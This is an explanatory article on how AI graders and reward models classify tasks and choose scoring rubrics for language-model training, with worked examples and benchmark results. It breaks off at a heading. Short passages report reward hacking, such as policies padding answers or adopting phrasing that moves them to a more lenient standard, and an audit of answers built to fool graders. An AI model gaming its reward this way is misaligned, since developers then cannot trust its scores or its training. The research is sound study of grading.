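# How AI graders choose which standard to apply, and what happens when that choice is disputed

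## How AI answers are graded and where the choice of standard comes in

Developers grade a language model's answers to compare the model with others and to train it. Grading often takes two steps. In the first, called the classification step, a person or a program decides what kind of task the answer belongs to, such as mathematics, creative writing or medical advice. The second step scores the answer using a standard made for that kind of task, meaning a set of criteria and their weights or order of priority. The classification can be wrong, and careful people can disagree about it. Courts face a similar problem when they have to decide what sort of dispute they are hearing before they know which rule applies.

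### Training on scores

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It receives a prompt, x, and writes an answer, y, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *grader* then gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a program, a trained reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a person. Training adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as maximizing the expected reward, often minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model.

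In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to the same prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the best gets about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two zero. Training pushes the policy toward the best answer and away from the worst. A standard that gave all four answers an extra 0.2 would not change these results. A standard affects what the policy learns only if it changes the order of the answers or the relative size of the gaps between them.

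The policy learns whatever raises the reward, including behavior nobody wanted. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. For example, Liu and colleagues point to models that learned to pad their answers because length alone raised the reward model's score.

### Programs, references and rubrics

A program can check some answers by itself. For its 2024 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek required the final answer to certain mathematics problems in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules could compare it with the known result. It ran solutions to programming problems against test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends such rules wherever possible, arguing that they resist manipulation. But a rule can reject a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form.

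A language model that compares the answer with a reference is more forgiving. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models from China, describes giving an older model a reference answer for each question and prompting it to score the new answer against that reference. The reference need not be the correct answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training in which, for tasks without a checkable result, a judge assesses whether each response is better than a fixed reference response.

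Where neither a program nor a reference will do, developers can write down what a good answer should contain. A *rubric* is a standard in the form of a list of criteria, each of which the grader checks separately. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the usual arithmetic. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault, and the judge returns a verdict vⱼ of 1 if the answer fits the description and 0 if it does not. The reward is

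r(x, y) = (sum of wⱼ · vⱼ over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for explaining the likely causes, and take off 4 for advising the user to stop a prescribed drug. An answer that earns the 5 and the 3 but gives the bad advice scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.4. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to affect the verdict on the next. The judge can also return "cannot assess".

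Plesner and colleagues call the judge that issues these verdicts a *verifier*. Elsewhere the word often means a program that checks an answer against a known result. In both senses, a verifier is a grader, usually one that returns pass or fail.

An older kind of grader is a reward model that developers train on human choices between pairs of answers. It has no written criteria and returns only a score. DeepSeek has since dropped these models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for other tasks the model being trained grades the answers, guided by a rubric.

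### Why one standard is not enough

A single false step invalidates a proof, however elegant the rest is. A poem has no correct result to match, and it could satisfy a checklist of facts and still be bad. Medical advice can be accurate in nine sentences and dangerous in the tenth, so its standard needs heavy penalties that would make little sense for poetry. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the broadest distinction, between verifiable tasks, which have a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable tasks, which have subjective criteria. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), most real tasks are ones that no program can check.

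*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing finished models. Before scoring, a classifier sorts each query into one of four types. For evidence reasoning, each criterion is pass or fail. For decision support, criteria about whether the user can act on the answer count five times as much as the others. For creative tasks, creativity gets triple weight, and for high-risk tasks, the system deducts 0.3 or 0.5 for violations. If the classifier is not confident enough about the type, the system uses pass/fail scoring. The same answer can therefore get quite different scores depending on how the classifier labels the query.

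Most large training systems contain the classification step, though few make it so explicit. Qwen3's developers covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason about images, uses a "task-routed" reward, which means that the classification step determines which standard or grader each answer is sent to. Numbers go to a numeric check, locations in a picture to a geometric one, and open-ended responses to a language model. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, each verifiable prompt is already paired with its verifier, so the developers classify the tasks before training begins. Other graders, such as the reward model RM-R1, classify the task as part of grading.

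### The two-stage score

One formula covers most of these designs. Let k stand for a category, p(k) for the weight that the classification step gives it, and rₖ(x, y) for the score that the answer would receive under that category's standard. Then

R(x, y) = Σₖ p(k) · rₖ(x, y),

where the weights add up to 1. *Hard routing* is the case in which one p(k) is 1 and the others are 0, so that a single standard decides everything. The formula follows Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, who speak of contexts rather than categories. They also apply it to ordinary reward models, in which nobody ever writes the weights down. On their account, a model trained on human choices may have absorbed the annotators' unstated assumptions about context, so the absence of a visible classification step does not show that nothing was classified.

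Suppose a user asks for a cheerful poem urging their father to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is a lively poem that does this, and it scores 0.9 as creative writing and 0.2 as medical advice. Answer B is a duller poem that sends the father to his doctor first, and it scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the classification step weights creative writing at 0.7 and medical advice at 0.3, A wins by 0.69 to 0.59. If it weights them equally, B wins by 0.65 to 0.55. The two answers tie when creative writing has a weight of 0.6, so a small change in the weights around that point can change which answer training rewards, even though the answers and the criteria stay the same.

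Pitis and colleagues use the same structure to separate two sources of error. For hard routing, the error in the score gap between two answers is at most the sum of two terms:

|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

Here Δ is the gap in score between the answers, c is the right category, ĉ is the category the grader picked, and a hat marks the grader's own estimate. The left-hand term is the error from judging badly under the right standard, and the right-hand term is the error from using the wrong standard. If the poem should be graded as a medical matter, the true gap between A and B is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. A grader that classifies it as creative writing finds a gap of +0.4. Even if it judges perfectly under both standards, it is off by 1.0 and prefers the wrong answer.

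The more precisely a category describes what the user wants, the easier it is to judge an answer within it, but the harder it is to pick the right category. Pitis and colleagues give the extreme case of a context that just names the preferred response, which makes judging trivial and leaves picking the right category as the whole task.

Grading errors are fairly common even when nobody disputes the standard. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models apply the same rubrics to long research reports, and the two agreed on 78.5% of the individual verdicts. Training seems to tolerate a fair number of such errors. Plesner and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of verifiers. Policies trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as verifier scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best verifier in each comparison, although one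 very weak verifier left the smallest policy worse than before training. Each prompt kept its own rubric throughout, so these experiments concern mistaken verdicts under a given standard. Choosing the wrong category may well do more damage, because it can replace all the criteria at once and skew the grading of every similar prompt in the same direction.

### Why people can dispute a classification

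Pitis and colleagues cite a figure of about 65% for how often human annotators agree on which of two answers is better, and they attribute much of the difficulty to context missing from the prompt. A classification can be open to argument for other reasons too.

Sometimes the facts are unclear. Pitis and colleagues give the example of a medical question whose best answer depends on whether the user is a doctor. A doctor asking about the maximum dose of a sedative needs the number, while for an anonymous member of the public the warnings may matter more. Both categories are clear, and a grader given the user's profession could choose between them. Here p(k) really is a probability, and averaging over the possibilities is sensible when the user's profession is unknown.

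In other cases the facts are known but the category is vague. An investor might ask for a summary of a company's debts that ends with a sentence on whether they look manageable. Under Chen and colleagues' scheme, this could count as evidence reasoning or decision support. Settling which would take a sharper definition of how much advice turns a summary into a decision task, not more information about the investor. Someone would still have to choose where to draw the boundary, and requests just on either side of it would be nearly identical.

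The hardest disputes arise when the choice between categories is itself a value judgement. For example, a student might ask for the most persuasive possible speech against vaccination for a school debate, a request that involves both persuasive writing and health. Leaving out inconvenient evidence may raise the speech's score under a standard for persuasion but will lower it under one for health information. The grader must therefore decide whether persuasion or accuracy should give way, and no further fact or definition can settle that question of priorities. Giving each category a weight of 0.5 would also be a value judgement rather than an estimate, because it treats the two aims as equally important.

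A grader's output does not show why a quality received a given weight. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a small network to set weights on qualities such as helpfulness and safety from the prompt alone. They found fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count heavily for a risky prompt and much less for help with mathematics. The network learned its weights from pairs of answers, each with a label for the preferred one. A high weight on safety might reflect an assumption about who is asking, a learned threshold for what counts as risky, or a judgment in the labels about how much safety matters.

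### Two counterparts in law

Courts have long had similar disputes, in which the label given to an issue affects which standard applies. In *characterization*, a court classifies an issue as, for instance, tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), contract, family or procedure, and that classification determines whose law or which rule governs. A passenger hurt in a taxi abroad may have a claim for breach of contract or a claim in tort, and the choice can change which country's law applies. Labels also affect the *standard of review*, which is how much a reviewing court defers to the decision it is checking. An American federal appeal court normally decides a question of law afresh but leaves a trial judge's finding of fact alone unless it is clearly wrong, so calling the disputed point law or fact can decide the appeal.

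Both practices resemble routing because the label comes first and determines which test applies. The people involved also have a stake in the label, so they argue over it, and judges have had to explain their choice publicly. Training involves no such argument, but if a certain way of writing moves a policy's answers to a more generous standard, training will make that way of writing more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

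## How a grader classifies a task and selects its criteria

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained RM-R1, a family of reward models, to compare two answers by reasoning about them instead of returning only a score. Each judgment starts by stating the task's category in words, which makes the classification step easy to follow. Other designs from 2025 and 2026 classify something else, such as a single criterion, or classify at a different time, and they go wrong in different places.

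### How RM-R1 reaches a verdict

RM-R1 receives a prompt and two answers, and writes a judgment that ends by choosing one of them. It is instructed to start by labeling the task as Reasoning or Chat. Reasoning covers tasks that involve mathematics or coding, or that require domain knowledge, multi-step inference or logical deduction. Chat covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help.

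For a Reasoning task, RM-R1 solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. For a Chat task, it writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion, justifies the weights and compares the answers under the rubric. A mistake in the grader's own solution can therefore make a Reasoning verdict wrong, while a Chat verdict depends on whether the rubric includes the right criteria.

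Chen and colleagues trained the main versions of RM-R1 in two stages. The model first learned to imitate just under 9,000 judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them were wrong, so OpenAI's o3 was given the correct verdicts and rewrote those. In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons. A judgment received a reward of +1 if it chose the answer that the dataset marked as better and −1 if it chose the other.

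That reward is +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, regardless of whether the category label was sensible. RM-R1 therefore learns to use whichever label tends to lead to the preferred answer in its training data, which may not be the label a careful person would give.

### What the classification added

Chen and colleagues added the parts of the design one at a time to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to see which ones helped. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

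| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with a rubric for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with imitation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

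Adding the classification raised accuracy on reasoning from 94.2 to 96.3 and the average from 90.1 to 90.8. Accuracy on chat fell from 93.0 to 92.3, but the chat part of RewardBench has only 358 pairs, so the drop is two or three pairs.

The gain on reasoning is larger, but classification may not be the cause. The version without classification wrote a rubric for every task, including mathematics. The version with classification labelled each task and solved those labelled Reasoning before judging them. Chen and colleagues made both changes together, so a grader that always attempted the problem first, without labelling it, might have done as well.

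Another set of RM-R1 models starts from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and their published prompt mentions no task categories. The 32-billion-parameter version averages 81.5 across three benchmarks, against 81.2 for the version that labels its tasks. This also suggests that a strong grader can manage without an explicit label, although the two versions started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect.

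### A question that fits both categories

In one published example, a user types "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. The question fits RM-R1's definitions of both Reasoning, because it requires domain knowledge, and Chat, because it is factual conversation.

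RM-R1 labeled the task Chat and wrote a rubric with the weights below. It compared the answers in words, without numerical scores, so the scores here, out of 10, are invented to show what the label could change.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 5 | 8 |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Clarity | 20% | 8 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 6.9 |

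With these scores, A wins narrowly under the Chat rubric. If the grader had chosen Reasoning and judged on accuracy alone, B would have won by 8 to 5. (RM-R1's instructions for Reasoning also mention completeness, so the real contrast would be less stark.) Even under Chat, B would win if accuracy's weight rose from 40% to 42% and the other weights shrank in proportion.

In the real example, RM-R1 labeled the question Chat and preferred B. It judged two of A's items, skin lesions and vision loss, not typical of the disease, and it rated B higher on all four criteria. The label probably did not change the verdict.

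Chen and colleagues gave the same pair to a version of the grader that had skipped the imitation stage. This version also classified the task as Chat, but its rubric gave 40% to relevance, 30% to comprehensiveness and 30% to clarity, with nothing for accuracy. Unlike the first grader, it preferred A. In RM-R1, the Chat label determines only that the grader will use a rubric, so agreement on the label is weak evidence that two graders are using the same standard.

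RM-R1 also has both answers in its input when it chooses the label and the weights. A long derivation in one answer might make a borderline question look like a Reasoning task, so the same question could get a different label with a different pair of answers.

### A rubric for the category, then checks for the task

A grader can keep a ready-made rubric for each category of task instead of writing every rubric from scratch. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* for software agents that operate phones and computers by tapping, clicking and typing. Their grader, AdaptRubric, judges from screenshots whether the agent carried out the user's instruction.

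AdaptRubric first assigns the instruction to one of eight families, such as finding information, creating or editing something, deleting, or sending a message. One family covers instructions with several goals, and another covers instructions that fit none of the others. Each family has a rubric listing steps to verify, common pitfalls and special rules. A language model then adds zero to two checks for the particular instruction. Each check must be based on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction.

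In one test, an agent was told to add text at the top of a note but put it below the existing content. Other graders found the requested text and marked the task as done. AdaptRubric combined its rubric for the creating and editing family of tasks with a specific check on placement, and caught the mistake.

Xiong and colleagues tested AdaptRubric on 1,409 recorded runs, using eight different language models as the judge. They report F1, a score that falls if a grader accepts failed runs or rejects successful ones. AdaptRubric averaged 86.6, against 84.9 and 81.1 for two earlier graders. With one of the judges, they also removed parts of the rubric:

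| Criteria given to the judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Family rubric and specific checks | 86.6 |
| Family rubric only | 84.6 |
| Specific checks only | 84.6 |
| Neither | 80.7 |

Either part alone provides about two thirds of the benefit. An instruction assigned to the wrong family would therefore probably still get some useful checks. However, a wrong family rubric could do more harm than a missing one, and the ablation does not cover that case.

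Training an agent with rewards from AdaptRubric raised the agent's success rate from 19.70% to 23.93%, compared with 23.08% for the next-best grader. Xiong and colleagues trained the agent in MobileWorld, where they count 117 tasks. If the test used those 117 tasks, the difference between the two graders is about one task. They had also used runs from MobileWorld to write the family rubrics, which may have given AdaptRubric a small advantage there.

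An instruction's family determines the main rubric and is also an input to the step that selects up to ten screenshots for the judge, so misclassifying the instruction can leave the judge with the wrong criteria and without the evidence it needs. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the family rubrics, which don't change once written, may miss new applications and specialized ways of working.

### Writing the standard before any answer exists

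AdaptRubric chooses its criteria after the agent has finished, though it classifies only the instruction. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead write the whole standard before the policy produces anything. They use this method for writing, instruction following and advice on decisions.

A small language model reads the prompt and gives it a task label. If the intent is unclear, or if there are several aims and none is clearly the main one, the model is instructed to answer "general" rather than guess. GPT-5 then uses the label and the prompt to write a weighted rubric. A separate model looks for hard constraints in the prompt, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and turns each into a short program that returns pass or fail. Every answer to that prompt is graded with the same rubric and programs.

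The label's definitions also classify the sickle-cell question better than RM-R1's do. They count a task as exact reasoning when its correctness depends more on reasoning steps than on recalling knowledge. Listing symptoms is mostly recall, so the question falls outside that category, whereas the phrase "domain knowledge" in RM-R1's definition includes it.

The final reward combines three scores between 0 and 1: s_r from the rubric, s_c from the programs and s_g from a judge's overall impression. If there is at least one hard constraint, the reward is

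R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) ÷ (2 + α),

and if there is none, it is

R = (s_r + α · s_g) ÷ (1 + α).

The number α controls how much the overall impression counts. Weng and colleagues set it to 1 when comparing finished answers and reduce it gradually during training.

The reward also depends on whether the system classifies a phrase in the prompt as a hard constraint or a loose preference, and this can matter more than the task label. Suppose a letter scores 0.9 on its rubric and 0.8 overall, with α at 1. If the prompt contains no hard constraint, the reward is 0.85. If the prompt says "about 150 words", the system treats that as a hard constraint, and the letter breaks it, the reward falls to 0.57, because a single hard constraint carries as much weight as the entire rubric.

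On RewardBench v2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench, the combined reward scored 85.1, compared with 80.0 for the same judge giving only its overall impression. With a weaker judge, the score rose from 66.3 to 78.1. For the stronger judge, using only the rubric gave 77.0, which is worse than using no rubric. Using the rubric and the overall impression together gave 84.7, and adding the programs raised this to 85.1.

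Training with the combined reward also improved the average scores of four different policies across five benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 8.7 points. In a controlled comparison using one of these policies and three of the benchmarks, the average score was 40.3 before training, 47.2 after training with the rubric alone, 47.8 with the overall impression added, and 49.9 with the programs added as well. These results support combining the signals, but they do not show how much the task label contributes, because every version with a rubric also had a label.

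An error made at the start affects every later answer to the prompt. The quality of the rubric depends on the model that writes it. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a large open model, the rubric-only score fell from 77.0 to 75.0, though the combined score fell only from 85.1 to 84.5. Technical faults can also change the standard. The system drops any program that still fails to run after three attempts to rewrite it. If no programs remain, the system divides their share of the reward between the rubric and the overall impression, and the prompt's explicit requirement has no automatic check.

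### Classifying each criterion

Many tasks are partly checkable. A question about a chart may have one correct number, but a good answer also needs to read the axes properly and explain the trend. Labeling the whole task "checkable" would ignore the explanation, and labeling it "open-ended" would leave the number to a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies each criterion separately. The method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images.

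Several language models write a rubric for each question before training begins. Each criterion may carry a *verifier tag*, which names a program that can check it, such as one for times, lists or positions in an image. If a criterion has a tag, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. Otherwise, a language model scores the answer on that criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.

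A judgment can easily be mistaken for a fact that a program can check. A program could test "The answer correctly describes the man's position" by comparing a true-or-false value with "true", but the language model would have made the real decision when it extracted that value. Yu and colleagues therefore still classify each task and offer rubric writers only the tags that suit its type. For reading text in an image, for example, they offer the text verifier.

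Using RLR³ instead of ordinary training on checkable final answers raised the average score over 15 benchmarks for each of three collections of training questions, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains cannot be attributed to the tags alone, because RLR³ also rewards intermediate steps and combines scores differently.

A separate audit by Yu and colleagues better isolates the effect of the programs. They wrote bad answers on purpose and counted how often the grader wrongly gave them credit. Replacing the programs with a judge hardly changed accuracy on ordinary answers (95.3% compared with 95.0%). But the rate of mistaken credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for answers that never stated a final result, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for answers designed to fool the grader.

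The programs do not remove the risk, because a language model still has to find the value they check. On answers designed to fool it, the grader gave mistaken credit more often for criteria with a tag (21.4%) than for those without one (13.7%). The grader also has to follow the tags. It used the right route and program only 82.0% of the time before special training, and every time afterwards.

Each criterion is also labeled essential or additional, and a score below 0.5 on any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. Suppose an answer scores 1, 1 and 0.4 on three equally weighted criteria. Its reward is 0.8, ignoring some rescaling, if the third criterion is additional, but zero if it is essential. Classifying criteria instead of tasks therefore narrows the scope of each mistake, but a mistake about which criteria are essential can still determine the whole reward.

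### Learning which reward model to use

The categories so far all have names that a person can read and dispute, but a router can also learn to choose between graders without naming any category. Wu and Lu (2025) observe in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that no reward model is best at everything; one may be strong on mathematics and weak on facts. Their system, BayesianRouter, takes a prompt and two answers and picks one of four small reward models to judge which answer is better. The policy then trains on that preference.

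The router learns in two stages. Before training the policy, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on about 50,000 pairs with known preferences and recorded which ones were right. From this record, the router learned to predict which reward model to use for a given pair. During the policy's training, the router estimates how useful each reward model is and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. For each pair, it draws a random value from each reward model's plausible range and picks the model with the highest value, so models with uncertain estimates can still be chosen.

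BayesianRouter beat the best single reward model on all five benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the trained policy's answers to the original model's, it scored 63.23 against 61.86. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 75.66 against 74.53.

The router improves much less on the best single reward model when the material is unfamiliar. Wu and Lu tested the version from the first stage on pairs for which at least one of the four reward models was right. On data similar to its training set, the router led to the correct preference 90.31% of the time, compared with 81.43% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, which was new to it, the figures were 87.92% and 87.65%, a difference of about eight pairs out of 2,939. For prompts with precise instructions, the router scored 65.60%, slightly below the 65.96% from choosing a reward model at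 random, while the best single reward model scored 70.92%.

The second stage, in which the router learns during training, should help it adapt, but the signal it learns from is questionable. The router gets more credit when the policy's training loss on a pair is low, which happens when the policy already leans toward the answer the chosen reward model preferred. A reward model that agrees with the policy can therefore look more useful than one that corrects it. In a simulation with known preferences, the second stage raised accuracy only from 87.92% to 88.23%.

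### Mixed rewards in a developer's own system

Large developers combine several of these methods. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at Inclusion AI trained its Ling 2.0 models, which have up to a trillion parameters. For mathematics and logic, the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one, and for code, it depends on test results. For web pages, the system runs the code, takes a screenshot and uses a model that can read images to rate the page's appearance and usability. For open-ended tasks, a language model compares pairs of answers from the model being trained, using rubrics for kinds of task such as translation, long answers and emotional dialogue. The 2026 reports on *Step 3.5 Flash* and *DeepSeek-V4* describe a similar division of methods by task.

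Ling 2.0 also takes difficulty into account, rewarding brevity more on mathematics problems labeled "easy". A correct answer gains up to 0.5α for being shorter than the other answers and loses up to 0.5α for being longer, where α is larger for easier problems. The shortest correct answer scores 1.2 and the longest 0.8 when α is 0.4, compared with 1.05 and 0.95 when α is 0.1.

The difficulty label has less influence than expected from these numbers, because Ling's training method rescales rewards within each group, as group relative policy optimization does. If every answer in a group is correct and only the lengths differ, α cancels out, and training favors short answers just as strongly for a hard problem as for an easy one. The label matters only when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

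The Ling Team reports that comparing answers within a group improved consistency in open-ended evaluations by 2 to 10%. This figure measures the effect of the comparison method, so it does not show whether the team sorted the tasks well.

### What the classifier sees

The designs differ most in what the classifier can read when it chooses. The table includes LASER, an earlier router that Wu and Lu used for comparison.

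| System | What it classifies | What it reads | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | A comparison | Prompt and both answers | While grading |
| AdaptRubric | An instruction | Instruction only | While grading |
| Weng and colleagues | A prompt and its constraints | Prompt only | Before training |
| RLR³ | Each criterion | Question and reference material | Before training |
| BayesianRouter | A pair of answers | Prompt and both answers | During training |
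| LASER | A batch of prompts | Prompts only | During training |

A classifier that reads only the prompt assigns the same standard to every answer to that prompt. This matters for training methods that compare answers within a group, because a difference in reward should reflect a difference in quality. If two answers to one prompt were graded by different standards, part of the gap between their scores would come from the standards. Graders that compare pairs have a related problem. RM-R1 applies one label to both answers in a pair, but it may label another pair of answers to the same prompt differently, so A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

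Hiding the answers also removes the most direct way for a policy to influence how the grader classifies its task. This protection is incomplete in a long conversation because the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies.

The answers can contain information that the classifier needs. A request for a low-sugar dinner recipe gives no obvious reason to apply medical criteria, but one answer might tell the reader to skip their insulin. A rubric written in advance may have no item for that. Weng and colleagues partly cover these cases with the judge's overall impression, which is independent of the rubric.

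Wu and Lu argue that a router should read the answers, because how well a reward model judges depends on the answers it compares. Their results fit that view. LASER, which reads only prompts, did worse than the best single reward model on all five benchmarks, while BayesianRouter did better. But LASER also picks one reward model for a whole batch of prompts and uses a different learning method, so the comparison does not show how much reading the answers helped.

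## How far the verdict depends on the standard chosen

Choosing a different standard changes which answer wins only if the two standards rank the answers differently and the grader applies the one it receives. Choosing the right standard therefore matters little when one answer is better in every respect, or when the grader judges the same way whatever the rubric contains. Lawyers similarly debate whether the standard of review changes what courts decide.

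### Pairs whose winner depends on the context

Pitis and colleagues use the term *context-aware preference modeling* for their two-step approach, in which the grader picks a context and then judges within it. To test the second step, they built pairs of answers whose winner depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers nutrition and the history of the topping, while answer B covers pineapple's effect on the pizza business. A should win if the criterion is nutritional and historical fact, and B if it is economic impact.

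The context was either a *criterion*, which names the quality that matters, or a *scenario*, which describes the user's situation (such as a student writing for a nutrition class) and leaves the grader to work out what matters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with at least 95% of the labels for each type of context. The table shows how often graders chose the intended answer.

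| Grader | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Without context, the graders could only guess, because each pair of answers appears twice, with a different answer winning each time. The experiment therefore shows that a standard can decide the verdict, but not how often it does. On Preference Bench, where one answer is usually better regardless of context, adding the context raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy only from 85.4% to 86.0%.

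The lower scores for scenarios matter for routing because a label such as "medical advice" is more like a scenario than a criterion. The grader still has to infer which qualities count.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of models on 1,881 questions from existing benchmarks, with and without extra details about the user. Each question left out something important. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure. In one version of the experiment, the models never saw the details, so only the evaluators' information changed.

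Without the details, AI graders preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 53.0% to 39.1%, and the rest were ties. With them, the graders preferred GPT-4o by 53.7% to 46.0%. The preferred model also changed for the other two pairs, although one of those pairs had been almost level. Graders agreed with one another more often when they had the details, by 8 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that they had been filling in the missing context differently.

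Human evaluators' rankings of the models changed less than the AI graders' did. The evaluators judged 100 questions for each pair of models, and the same model stayed ahead in all three pairs when only the evaluators saw the details. GPT-4o overtook Gemini only when the models had also received the details before answering. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI graders check each stated requirement more mechanically than people do, which magnifies small differences between answers.

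### The same answers under different criteria

A more direct test keeps the grader and the answers fixed and replaces the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of answers. Human experts wrote a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Graders chose the better answer about 58% of the time when they wrote their own rubrics, and using the human rubrics instead raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points.

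The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that a person would take for granted. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt doesn't mention them. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs of answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult ones, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Even with the human rubrics, the graders' verdicts were wrong about 15% of the time.

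A grader that weights all criteria equally can prefer a wrong answer even when the criteria are sensible. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than one that names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

The grading method can also change the result. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers graded AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a court order or drafting an email to a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work at three levels of quality, from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one piece from each level with an expert-written rubric or chose the better piece in each pair. The lawyers alternated between the two methods, and none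 graded the same task both ways.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments favoring the higher level (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A correlation of 1 means the method recovered the intended order on every task, and 0 means no relation on average. The gap grows when the lawyers' comparisons are pooled because their individual errors tend to cancel out, but adding more lawyers does not help if the rubric rewards something other than the intended quality. Two pieces from different levels received the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time.

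However, the lawyers who compared pieces may have been partly rewarding length. The higher-quality piece was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker piece in 300 pairs with a version longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The excellent piece's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate the effect of length, they assumed that it helped the excellent piece in the original pairs as much as it hurt it in the new ones. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then

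70.3 = 50 + Q + L and 43.7 = 50 + Q − L.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. Not all of that is necessarily bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues. But the result makes it hard to treat comparison as a neutral measure of quality and fault the rubrics for not matching it.

Eight AI graders also recovered the intended order better when they compared pieces directly than when they scored them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the higher-level piece 89.0% of the time by comparison but only 46.5% of the time with a rubric. For GPT-5.4, the rubric's penalties were a large part of the problem. On average, excellent pieces earned more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but lost more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower (7.3 against 7.5). When Yang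 and colleagues removed the penalties, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent work above the intermediate work on 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

### Judges that barely respond to the standard

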